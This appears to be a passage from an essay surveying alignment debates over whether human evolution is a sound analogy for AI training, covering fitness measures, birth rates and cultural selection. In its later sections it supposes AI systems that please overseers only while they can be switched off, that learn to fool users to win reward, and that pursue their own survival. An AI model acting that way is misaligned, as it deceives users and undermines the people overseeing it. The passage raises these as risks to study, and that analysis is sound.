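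Humans also look successful by other measures, such as biomass. *The Selfish Machine* puts people and their livestock at more than 96% of the total mass of mammals. But cattle outweigh people because we farm them, and few of us would want AI to make humanity successful in the same way.

A more basic objection is that selection favors alleles that outcompete others in the same population, whether or not the species becomes more numerous. The commenter TekhneMakre illustrated this with a gene that helps its carriers but slightly harms everybody. Suppose carriers always leave 5% more offspring than non-carriers. While the gene is rare, the population grows by 2% per generation, but once everyone has it, the population shrinks by 3.4%. The gene still spreads to everyone, and the population then halves about every 20 generations. *Thoughts on Evo-Bio Math and Mesa-Optimization* similarly argues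 that selection within a sexual species favors having a larger share of the species' descendants, however many there are in total.

Cannell answered, correctly, that groups and species compete too, so a gene that ruins its species can fail in the long run. TekhneMakre replied that nearly all the selection that shaped human bodies and minds took place between genes within the species. TekhneMakre's position is stronger, because competition between species may explain which species still exist, but it happens far too rarely to build something as complicated as a brain.

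Birth rates are the other obvious problem for Cannell. They have fallen below replacement in many countries, although the world average was still about 2.3 children per woman when he was writing. He regards predictions of a shrinking population as circular, since they assume the failure they are supposed to prove. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), a dialogue with Cannell, TekhneMakre replies that people's behavior already shows what they want. Technology made people numerous, but they developed it for their own reasons. Their behavior when they have a choice is a better test, and many choose to have sex without having children. Sperm banks also have to pay donors, even though men who cared only about spreading their genes would pay to donate.

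Cannell points to exceptions, such as men who go to great lengths, and even break the law, to father children by sperm donation. He adds that selection always involves many individual failures, so only the result for the species matters. By the end of the dialogue, TekhneMakre had given up the claim that evolution has goals from which people could depart, but still held that a process can select strongly for one thing and produce a mind that pursues another. Soares's argument requires only this second claim.

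Soares had said much the same in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022). He asks readers whether they would agree to be killed and replaced by something that used their atoms to spread their genes as widely as possible. Almost nobody would, even among people who love their children. He accepts that evolution can't want anything, but this doesn't reassure him, because a powerful AI might decide that human wishes were just as incoherent and ignore them.

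Cannell also limits his reassurance to a future with many AI systems, in which the failures of some are diluted by the rest. He compares one system taking over the world to a single medieval person gaining magical powers. He gives such a world a 50% to 90% chance of still doing reasonably well by genetic fitness, which he says would leave a high risk of disaster.

### Counting whatever lasts

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, proposed a broader measure of success in 2024. She argues that natural selection in its widest sense favours whatever tends to exist, including genes, ideas that stick in the mind, tools that are easy to copy and rocks that have settled at the bottom of a mountain. People may not have as many children as they could, but she thinks they have a decent chance of lasting a very long time and spreading to other stars, as well as a large chance of destroying themselves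 first. If they do spread, they will have done astonishingly well on this measure, helped by urges that evolved for life on the savannah.

Critics replied that she had changed the measure. The standard equations of selection contain no term for total existence, and selection can favour individuals who are driving their own group to extinction. The new measure is also very easy to satisfy, since, as one commenter noted, even a cold, dead universe would last a very long time.

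The choice of organism matters too. *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* (2024) observes that bacteria and trees arguably make up more of life than humans do. Bacteria have lasted for billions of years without planning, so it isn't clear that intelligence was much of an improvement for survival.

For AI, the most important objection is that survival helps with almost any goal. People who want to paint, pray or raise children all need to stay alive, so we should expect humanity to try to survive. An AI with goals its makers hated would try to survive too. By Grace's measure it would be a success, even though this is the outcome that worries Soares.

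### Fitness as a measurement

Kaj Sotala questions whether selection has a single target. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023), he imagines a breeder with 36 light moths, 48 intermediate ones and 16 dark ones. The breeder prefers light moths and breeds from all of them, three-quarters of the intermediate ones and half the dark ones. If each chosen moth contributes 100 gene copies to the next generation, each copy of the light allele leaves 45 copies on average and each copy of the dark allele leaves 32.5.

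Those numbers are the fitnesses of the two alleles, but the breeder was selecting for colour, and fitness only measures how strong that selection was. Sotala says the arithmetic is the same if hungry birds do the choosing. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) supports this reading, since it argues that fitness measures how intense selection is under all four main definitions. But biologists still debate what selection improves, if anything, which Fromhage, Jennions and colleagues call a long-standing problem in *Fitness as the organismal performance measure guiding adaptive evolution*.

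The traits that selection favours also keep changing. Factory soot made dark moths harder for birds to see, and light moths regained the advantage once the air was cleaner. Sotala contrasts this with training an AI to recognise pictures, where the developers keep rewarding the same thing.

Sotala also denies that contraception broke an old link between sex and children. Foragers limited their families long before contraception, often by killing or abandoning newborns. In one study of the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended this way. Farmers, whose children could work, wanted larger families. Sotala infers that selection gave people several desires, including one for children, and a flexible way of weighing them against one another. If so, people who have few children today are still weighing their desires in the way selection shaped them to. An AI trained consistently for one purpose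 might keep to it even better.

One reply was that the traits being selected change, but the criterion for selecting them stays the same. Dark moths spread in sooty cities because they survived and reproduced better, whereas a breeder could pick a colour at random. Training a program to play Go also rewards different tactics as its opponents improve, but the aim is still to win.

The same critic argued that old desires can lead to new behaviour. Curiosity, altruism and the fear of death are ancient, but for most of history people could do little about smallpox. Then, very quickly by evolutionary standards, they eradicated it. An AI might similarly please people only because they can switch it off, and behave very differently once they can't.

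Sotala agrees that a trained system may stop serving its trainers' purpose when conditions change, but not that human history shows it will become unrecognisable. His critic thinks the first claim is enough to justify the worry. Sotala's hope also depends on developers being able to train for exactly what they intend. If they reward an AI whenever users seem satisfied, they reward fooling users as much as helping them, as long as the two look the same in training.

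### What each argument needs

| Measure of success | How people are doing | Has culture escaped it? |
|---|---|---|
| A gene's share of the population | Many knowingly pass up chances to spread their genes | Largely, over the past few centuries |
| The number of people | About eight billion | Not so far |
| How often people copy an idea or practice | Varies from one practice to another | No |
| How long anything lasts | Too early to say | It can't |

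Customs survive only if people keep copying or relearning them, so culture never escaped selection if cultural selection counts as feedback. But a custom can spread even as its followers' genes become rarer, as small-family norms have. Culture may therefore have escaped genetic selection while remaining subject to cultural selection.

Soares's argument needs only the row about genes. He warns that people came to pursue things other than what natural selection had shaped them for, and this holds whether or not cultural selection helped determine those things. If it did, his example changes slightly, because a second process with a different standard of success partly took over from the first. Something similar could happen to AI systems that learn from one another, if the methods they copied most were not the ones their developers wanted.

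Cannell's argument depends on the number of people being the right measure and on a future with many AI systems. Sotala's doesn't depend on any overall measure, but it does depend on developers choosing the right training target and sticking to it.

Pope's argument assumes that selection on genes was too slow to steer what people learned. Cultural selection is compatible with that premise but is more of a problem for his conclusion. He treats culture mainly as a growing supply of training data, which AI developers already provide. If culture was also a selection process, in which people tried out practices and the ones they copied survived, more data would not reproduce all of it. AI systems that invented methods, copied them from one another and dropped the failures would be a closer match, which strengthens Mowshowitz's objection that AI research could closely resemble culture.
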